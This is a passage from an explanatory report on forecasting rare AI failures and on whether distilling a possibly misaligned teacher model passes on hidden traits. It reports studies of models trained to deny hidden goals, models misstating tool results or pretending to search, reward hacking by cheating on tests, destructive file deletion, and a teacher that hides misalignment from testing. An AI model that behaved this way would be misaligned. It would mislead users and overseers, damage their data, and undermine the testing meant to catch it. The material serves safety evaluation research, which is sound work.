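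Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They steered a model towards harmful answers, much as König and colleagues steered their teachers, and weighted the results to estimate the unsteered model's rate. Their estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They checked most of these estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, so the method's accuracy for much rarer behaviour is uncertain.

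*PosteriorBench*, a larger comparison by Xun, Johnson and colleagues (November 2026), is less encouraging. They sampled a billion short answers from a small Qwen model and chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, such as mentioning goblins or swearing, with rates from about one in 10 to one in 100,000. They then tested how well various methods could produce realistic examples of each behaviour, and found none that was both faithful and light on compute.

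They also used each method's samples to estimate the rates.

| Method | Typical error in the estimated rate |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing or mixing system prompts that bring out the behaviour | 20-fold to 90-fold |
| Fine-tuning on real examples, about 4 million model runs | 4-fold |
| The same, mixed with the original model | 3-fold |

When a method was a poor match for the real behaviour, it mostly underestimated the rate, so a developer who relied on it would think the student safer than it is. Steering failed completely on 9 of the 21 tasks, including all those involving goblins. Whether steering worked depended more on what the behaviour was than on how rare it was, which may explain why it worked well for Angell and colleagues.

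The most accurate method is inefficient for anyone who only wants the rate. It uses most of its 4 million runs for plain sampling, to find real examples to train on. Even a behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000 would appear about 30 times in those samples, and counting the cases would give its rate to within about 40%.

For now, plain sampling is the safest way to put an upper limit on a student's rate of bad behaviour. Methods that take less compute are more useful for finding examples. One confirmed example proves that the student can misbehave and gives the developer something to test the judge on. If a search finds nothing, though, the rule of three does not apply to the number of prompts tried, because those prompts are not a random sample of real use.

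## From a rate per use to incidents in deployment

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million clean tests. Whether one in a million is low enough depends on how often people will use the student. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ at each use, independently of the other uses, and people use it $N$ times. The expected number of incidents is

$$Np$$

and the chance of at least one incident is

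$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

The table gives both for a million uses.

| Failure rate | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | >99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | >99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | >99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |

Over a million uses, cutting the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 prevents 900 incidents on average, but at least one is still practically certain. Cutting it from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million prevents less than a tenth of an incident on average, but it lowers the chance of any incident from 9.5% to 1%.

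When $Np$ is well below 1, the two formulas give almost the same number, but the shortcut becomes inaccurate as $Np$ approaches 1. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues use $Np$ as the chance of at least one harmful output in a day, although $Np$ equals 1 there. The true chance is 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful output.

The expected count is the right measure for harms that are individually small but add up, such as invented citations or rude replies. If a single case is too many, for example if the student helps someone make a weapon that could kill thousands, the chance of at least one case should be used instead. To keep that chance below 1% over $N$ uses, the rate per use has to be below about $0.01/N$. For a million uses, that is 1 in 100 million, and it would take about 300 million tests with no bad behaviour to establish a rate that low.

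### From test situations to ordinary use

Both formulas need the rate per use, but most tests measure how often a model misbehaves in situations that invite it. If such a situation arises in a share $t$ of uses, and the student misbehaves in a share $q$ of those, then

$$p = tq$$

One student in the deletion experiment chose a destructive action first on 8.8% of ambiguous tasks, and another did so on 59.8%. If one use in 10,000 poses a task like that, a million uses would lead to about 9 incidents with the first student and 60 with the second. If one use in 100 does, the numbers would be 880 and 5,980. A forecaster may therefore be more uncertain about $t$, the share of uses that pose such a task, than about how the student would behave on one.

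The two kinds of rate can be far apart. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, published by OpenAI) compares GPT-5.4's rates of bad behaviour on hard prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, with its rates in ordinary ChatGPT conversations in March 2026. The last column is the hard-prompt rate divided by the ChatGPT rate.

| Unsafe content | Rate on hard prompts | Live rate per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
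| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

The ratio between the test rate and the live rate varies twentyfold, so no single factor converts one into the other. On non-violent wrongdoing, the hard prompts produced no failures, yet the model failed about once in 9,000 live replies. The hard prompts also predicted trends poorly. When the live rate for a type of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, they predicted the right direction in 7 of 13 cases.

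A developer with an existing product can avoid estimating $t$ separately. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to judge the replies. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the share of bad replies is already a rate per use. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the same 13 cases, with a typical error in the rate of a factor of 1.5.

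The simulation's predictions can still be far off. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they expect to be able to reduce those differences. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model, but it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed most.

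### Rates and volumes in 2026

The same paper gives live rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, the model before it in the study. These are some of the 20 behaviours the researchers tracked.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
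| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |

To turn such rates into incidents, we need the volume of use. The news site TechRound reports that OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. OpenAI has published no newer daily count, according to the software firm Elfsight. The current number is probably higher, since weekly users rose from about 900 million in February 2026 to 1.2 billion in November, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

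If GPT-5.4 had written 2.5 billion replies a day at these rates, it would have misstated or invented tool results about 5 million times a day and reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs about 130,000 times. These figures illustrate scale and are not counts of real incidents, because GPT-5.4 wrote only some of ChatGPT's replies and the study left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000, those errors alone would account for nearly all the measured cases of reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

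At this volume, a rate can be too low to measure and still cause many incidents. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would occur 12,500 times in a day's 2.5 billion replies. A failure that happens once in 10 million replies would occur about 250 times a day, but it would have only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million replies. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses a rate of one in a billion as its example. At that rate, there would still be a 92% chance of at least one failure each day.

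### When failures are not independent

The formula for the chance of at least one incident assumes that uses are independent and that each has the same known probability of an incident. But copies of a student share the same weights, so if its rate is higher than the developer thinks, it is higher in every copy. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the student never fails and a 1% chance that it fails once in 10,000 uses, perhaps because training runs differ. Its average rate is then one in a million, so the expected number of incidents in a million uses is 1, the same as if the uses were independent. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one incident in those million uses, but the real chance is 1%, and if that happens there will be about 100 incidents.

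Even when the developer knows the rate, uses are not independent, because many of them involve the same prompt. A company's software may send one template thousands of times a day, a news story may lead many users to ask the same question, and attackers share prompts that work. Given the same form, a thousand copies of one student are likely to make the same mistake, rather than the variety of mistakes a thousand human clerks would make.

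If failures arrive in bunches of $m$, the chance of at least one becomes roughly

$$1-e^{-Np/m}$$

If 100 incidents are expected each month and they occur separately, a month with none is practically impossible. If they come in bunches of 50, about one month in seven has none. A quiet month is then only weak evidence that the problem has gone, and a bad month can be much worse than $Np$ suggests. But a developer who finds the cause of one incident may be able to prevent the whole bunch.

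Williams and colleagues found that, for the median behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes OpenAI made to its system prompts during the deployment may explain some of this variation.

Attackers can also cause bunches of incidents by retrying the same prompt. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in about 460. For misuse, the average rate over all prompts can therefore matter less than the rate on the worst prompt that anyone finds.

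### Forecasting the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, February 2025) describes a method for using a much smaller test to predict how bad the worst prompts in deployment will be.

1. Collect test prompts from the same source as the prompts that users will send.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability $p_i$ that the answer shows the behaviour. This takes many sampled answers, or a single run of the model if the behaviour consists of one fixed answer.
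3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises as $p_i$ rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score gets a share of about 1 in 1,000, the next 2 in 1,000, and so on.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $\psi(n) = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

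The second step makes this possible. A test that records only failures treats 1,000 refusals as identical, even though one of those prompts may have had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and another a one-in-a-trillion chance. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share above a high value falls roughly in a straight line as that value rises, but this is an assumption and may not hold for a particular model.

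For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a probability $p$ of one in a million, and that $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by 30% with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The line then gives forecasts of 1 in 16,000 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1 in 870 for the worst of 100,000, and about 1 in 110 for the worst of a million.

The same line gives a forecast of the chance of at least one failure when prompts have different probabilities:

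$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If all the $p_i$ are equal, this is the formula from the start of the section. The researchers took the probabilities for the rare, dangerous prompts from the line and those for the common prompts from the test. They found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to fail.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues tested four Claude models with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts about each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small subsets of these prompts and compared them with the worst prompt in much larger subsets.

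Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of sizes, starting from as few as 100 prompts, 72% were within a factor of ten and the average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

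Forecasts based on 1,000 prompts were off by about 20-fold on average when estimating the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 uses. An error that large is too big to distinguish a 1% risk from a 20% one.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. When no test prompt had a probability above 50% but a prompt in the larger set did, the method forecast this 75% of the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the system prompt varied instead of the user's question.

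The largest extrapolation in the study was about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test prompts to one day of ChatGPT use would be a 2.5-million-fold extrapolation. The study's test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works when users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

#### Later tests and alternatives

A test on real prompts gave worse results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

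They show mathematically where such errors come from. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. A curve in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. The worst problem for safety is a rare and dangerous kind of prompt missing from the test, because it makes the forecast too low and the test scores don't reveal the error. If one prompt in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while 2.5 billion daily prompts would contain 250,000.

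Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst scores fall on the line. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the improvement was only about threefold. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model could learn to lower the measured score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

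Angell and colleagues improved the measurements that go into the forecast by replacing the single fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates of how likely the model was to give any harmful answer. They used these estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on new requests. This makes the second step more realistic, but the forecast still doesn't cover kinds of prompt missing from the test.

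In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) extrapolate across models instead of prompts. Their method needs two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. They reverse the change that training made to the next-token probabilities, then continue past the original model in the same direction until the failure becomes common. They count failures in about 1,000 outputs and use the probabilities of the failing outputs to estimate the rate in the trained model.

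In one test, a model had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison took. Two thousand ordinary samples usually contained no failures, so they could not show whether training had helped. Of 41 estimates of this and other failures, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, and the method worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. A developer who gives a student further safety training after distillation will have the versions from before and after that training, and could try the method on them. It gives the rate of a known failure on chosen prompts, so the developer still has to estimate how often those prompts arise in deployment.

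### When a small rate does not matter

A failure matters less if someone can undo it. A student that archives the wrong file once in 10,000 uses causes 100 incidents in a million uses, each of which takes a user perhaps a minute to fix. If it permanently deleted the wrong file at the same rate, users could lose 100 files.

A failure may also do no harm if a person or program catches it in time. If a check stops a share $d$ of failures, the expected number of harmful incidents is $Np(1-d)$, so a check that stops 99% of failures reduces that number as much as a hundredfold cut in the rate. This calculation uses an average catch rate, and a check that relies on a copy of the same student may miss the failures that recur most often. Failures also accumulate until the developer responds. At 2.5 billion uses a day, or about 100 million an hour, a failure with a rate of one in a million would happen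 about 100 times before a developer who needed an hour to notice it could respond.

Finally, a small rate may add no incidents if the system the student replaces had a rate at least as high. GPT-5.4 presented uncertain information as certain about once in 400 replies, which is not rare, but GPT-5.2 did so just as often. Other rates did change when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2: false statements about tools tripled, while needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half. A single total would hide these opposite changes, and it could also hide a new behaviour, such as the calculator trick, which first appeared with GPT-5.1.

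The comparison should cover the number of incidents as well as the rate, because people may use the new system more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Developers often distil a model to make it cheaper, which also gives people a reason to use it more. A student that fails half as often per use as the old model, but gets three times as much use, causes 50% more incidents.

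## Deciding whether to use the student

Suppose a teacher sometimes deletes files that it should have archived. It makes this mistake in 2% of the situations that can trigger it, and one use in 10,000 creates such a situation. If people will use its student 10 million times a day, there will be 1,000 of these situations a day, in which the teacher would cause 20 incidents. Leaving out their noisiest results, König and colleagues measured students inheriting roughly 0.05 to 0.6 of the teacher's rate. A student in that range would cause between 1 and 12 incidents a day.

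This forecast uses percentage points and does not account for the baseline. In log-odds, where the baseline matters, transfer ratios in the same experiments range from 0.22 to 0.56.

| Scale | Baseline rate in triggering situations | Incidents a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 1 in 10,000 or lower | 1–12 |
| Log-odds | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3–2.0 |
| Log-odds | 1 in a million | 0.009–0.26 |

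The lowest figure is about one incident every four months.

The training run may also fail to pass on the trait. In the deletion experiment, 3 of 15 students ended up no worse than the original model. If the developer's run has the same 20% chance of failing, there is an 80% chance that the student causes 1 to 12 incidents a day and a 20% chance that it stays at its baseline. This lowers the average forecast by only a fifth, from 1–12 incidents a day to about 1–10.

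Before anyone trains the student, most of the uncertainty in the forecast comes from the choice of scale and the unknown baseline. Together they change the forecast by a factor of 50 to 100. The transfer ratio in percentage points changes it by a factor of 12, and the chance of a clean run changes it by a factor of less than 2.

Once the student exists, the developer can put it in 10,000 triggering situations and count its mistakes, which makes the transfer forecast largely unnecessary. A rate of 1.2% would produce about 120 mistakes. If there were none, the expected harm would be at most 0.3 incidents a day. The developer still wouldn't know how often triggering situations arise. If "one in 10,000" was a guess, and the true frequency could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the estimate of 1 to 12 incidents a day widens to 0.1 to 120. The developer can narrow that range by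 sampling real requests, but not by running more tests of the same kind.

### Rates that pass a test and still cause harm

A developer who doesn't know what triggers the behaviour has to test on ordinary requests. Ten thousand of them would contain about one triggering situation, so even the student that causes 12 incidents a day would have a 99% chance of making no mistakes. If it made none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 incidents a day.

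In general, $n$ clean tests rule out rates above about $3/n$, and $N$ uses make at least one incident likely if the rate is above about $1/N$. A student can pass the test and still cause harm if its rate per use, $p$, satisfies

$$\frac{1}{N} < p < \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 tests and a billion uses, this range runs from 1 in a billion to 3 in 10,000. The top is 300,000 times the bottom. Jones and colleagues point out that such a gap is normal. The student in the example would reach a billion uses in 100 days and cause between 100 and 1,200 incidents by then.

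Each tenfold increase in the number of clean tests lowers the upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour tenfold. Testing in situations that can trigger the behaviour lowers it faster. If one use in 10,000 is such a situation, 10,000 clean tests of those situations are equivalent to 100 million ordinary ones, and the upper limit falls to 3 in 100 million. That would still allow up to 30 incidents in a billion uses, and it assumes that the developer has thought of every situation that matters.

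### Distilling a model that may be misaligned

In the cases so far, the developer knew what was wrong with the teacher. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have made two arguments about a teacher that may be seriously misaligned in ways nobody has found.

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025) that distillation might remove a model's misalignment while keeping its skills. He mainly considers a model that gained its skills through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The developer would train the base model from before that stage to imitate the finished model, at a small fraction of the original cost.

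The main hope is that the developer can be more selective about data the second time. The tasks that made the teacher capable may also have rewarded cheating, and removing all the cheating might have sacrificed too much skill. But the finished teacher can generate examples on any tasks, so the developer can choose ones on which it seldom cheats and discard the cases where it does. If being rewarded for cheating made the teacher misaligned, the student might never become misaligned.

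This requires a starting model that is not itself misaligned, and a cause of misalignment that the skills don't depend on. Greenblatt lists ways this could fail. The bad examples may be too subtle to filter out. The teacher's outputs may reveal so much about the teacher that the student develops a similar internal structure, even if no single example is bad. Finally, any sufficiently capable model trained this way may become misaligned, which would leave little hope. Greenblatt rates the whole family of techniques as only mildly to moderately promising.

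Later work on subliminal learning makes the second failure more worrying, because hidden transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, which is also when Greenblatt's method is cheapest. The low cost lets a developer try distillation repeatedly, but this helps only if the developer can measure whether an attempt has worked, which they can't do when the student's rate is in the gap described above.

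#### The double bind

Alek Westover and colleagues made the second argument earlier in 2026, and *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) restates it as the "Distillation Double Bind". Suppose the teacher is capable enough to behave well whenever someone tests it, and the developer distils it into a weaker model. If the misalignment transfers, the student should be worse at hiding it, so testing the student gives evidence about the teacher. If the misalignment doesn't transfer, the developer has a more capable model it can trust. The argument fails if the student inherits both the misalignment and enough skill to conceal it.

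Nobody has tested the double bind as a whole, because no available test model reliably hides its misalignment in this way. Prasanna and colleagues tested the two halves separately.

For the first half, they used 14 altered copies of Llama-3.3-70B as teachers. Each had a hidden quirk, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained to deny it. They made the students by training the original Llama on each teacher's answers to ordinary requests, then asked the students questions such as what makes them different from other assistants. Under a system prompt that told the model to state its special goal, the teachers admitted their quirks in 22% of answers and the students in 65%. The students' figure is the highest of 35 measurements taken during training, but giving the teachers the same advantage would raise theirs only to 26%.

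The result depended heavily on the student's base model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the same answers admitted the quirks only 18% of the time, less often than the teachers. This is a problem for the original proposal to use an unrelated, weaker student. The researchers now suggest distilling a model into the version of itself from before reinforcement learning, but they concede that this version may already have some of the skills needed to hide.

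The researchers also tried to teach a student mathematics without passing on the teacher's preference for an animal, which stood in for misalignment. A student trained once on 16,000 examples showed the preference in 34% of its answers. A student trained 16 times on 1,000 examples showed it in 2%, close to the untrained model's 1%, and was no worse at mathematics. When the student reworded the teacher's answers before training on them, the preference fell to 5%, but accuracy was only 53%, compared with 77% without rewording. The researchers don't know why repetition helps, or whether it would work for real misalignment.

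### A student that inherits a little

The double bind fails for the student that wrongly deletes 1 to 12 files a day. It will almost certainly pass 10,000 ordinary tests, so the developer gets neither evidence about the teacher nor a safe replacement. This can happen even if the student has no ability to hide its behaviour, because behaviour that rare can go unnoticed.

The developer also learns almost nothing about the teacher from the student's clean result. If the developer thought there was a 50% chance that the teacher had the trait, the student passing the test would lower that to about 49.8%.

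The best reply is that asking the student about its traits can provide evidence even without incidents. One quirk in Prasanna and colleagues' experiment was becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on, which single answers cannot show. Students trained only on single answers still described this quirk more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.5% for their teacher. Removing every training answer that displayed a quirk did not significantly change how often students admitted to it. A student might therefore reveal a trait when asked, even if it almost never acts on it.

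That is an advantage over counting incidents, but the method is least reliable for rare traits. Teachers displayed their quirks in 0.01% to over 80% of training answers, and the less often they did so, the less their students tended to admit. The method also seems to need a teacher that is in some sense aware of its quirk. Students of a second set of teachers, which were probably less aware of their quirks, admitted them only 7% of the time. A teacher that habitually deletes files may not be aware of the habit at all, so the method may miss it.

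False alarms are common too. The researchers trained a student on a teacher with no quirk and gave 50 of the student's answers to an auditor model. Under the system prompt that requires a special goal, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden quirk in only 18% of trials. It usually reported a made-up goal of maximising user engagement.

Bad actions, like confessions, need to be interpreted with caution. In Dang and colleagues' single-turn test, a student of the deletion-prone teacher was only about twice as likely to take a destructive first action as a student of a harmless one, so a single such action is weak evidence against a teacher. *Model Incrimination* notes that a worrying action can also result from confusion, and recommends reading the model's reasoning for possible causes and then changing the situation to test them.

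A developer who plans to train a student further can't assume that a low rate of bad behaviour after distillation will last, even if the student seems to be a usable replacement. *Countdown-Code* distilled several models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. The students almost never cheated at first. After reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test, however, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems. It had not learned to cheat under the same reinforcement learning without distillation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero with or without distillation, so the outcome depends on the student.

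The double bind is therefore a good reason to examine a student closely, particularly if it shares the teacher's base model, but finding no visible problem is not enough to trust the student. Greenblatt makes a more modest argument, which holds up better as long as the developer can measure how much bad behaviour remains.

### Comparing the alternatives

The table applies the main options to the file-deleting teacher. It uses percentage points, a baseline of 1 in 10,000 triggering situations and the same 10 million uses a day.

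| Choice | Incidents a day |
| --- | --- |
| Use the teacher itself | 20 |
| Use the student as trained | 1–12 |
| Replace some of the teacher's answers and retrain | 0.3–2.4 |
| Train several students and keep the best | 0.1, if one is clean |
| Train on a different teacher | 0.1, plus any harm from the new teacher's faults |
| Keep the student out of 90% of triggering situations | 0.1–1.2 |

Refusing to release the student doesn't help if people then use the teacher. The student is safer unless its lower price leads to much more use. If it causes 12 incidents a day at the teacher's level of use, it would need about 1.7 times as much use to cause as many incidents as the teacher. If it causes 1 a day, it would need nearly 20 times as much.

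The figures for replacing answers are rough, because they assume that 19% of the inherited rise remains, as in the blackmail replication.

If each training run has an independent 20% chance of being clean, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one clean student. The developer should train each student on the full data set, since some traits didn't show up when Dong and colleagues used small data sets. Training several students can also help to find an unknown trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* compares the weight changes from different data sets written by one teacher. The trait is the part of the change that stays consistent across data sets, and the developer can amplify it to see what it does. The method recovered animal preferences, but a rare tendency to delete files would probably be much harder to find.

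Changing the teacher removes the known fault but introduces others that haven't been identified. Choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student's should weaken hidden transfer, as in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, but it gives less protection against faults that show in ordinary text.

Limiting use is the only option here that does not depend on how the trait transfers. For deletion, the developer could make the student archive files by default and ask a person before deleting anything. This is probably the best first step, because it turns most incidents into a minor nuisance even if the forecast was wrong. Where no such limit exists, a small release can be a further test. At 100,000 uses a day, the student would cause an incident about once every nine days at worst. After 30 days without one, the developer could rule out a rate above 1 in a million, provided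 someone would have noticed an incident.

If the mistakes are trivial, such as an odd choice of file name, releasing the student as trained may be reasonable. But if developers suspect that the teacher is deliberately hiding something, none of the figures in the table is a safe guide, because such a model could save its bad behaviour for when it does the most damage.

### What to record

Dang and colleagues argue that a model's safety record should say which teacher it came from, since its training data may show nothing wrong. A useful record would also include:

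- the teacher's rate on stated prompts, and how the developer cleaned its answers
- the full training recipe, and the results of every student and control, including rejected students
- the number of tests, where the prompts came from, the system prompts and the judge's error rates
- the estimated share of real uses that are triggering situations, with its source
- the expected number of uses and incidents, and what would make the developer withdraw the student
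- any later training, after which the tests need repeating.

For the file-deleting student, the central entry might read: "The student wrongly deleted a file in 11 of 10,000 triggering situations. A random sample of a million real requests contained 100 such situations. At 10 million uses a day, we expect about one incident a day and probably fewer than three. We will withdraw the student if it causes more than five incidents in a day."
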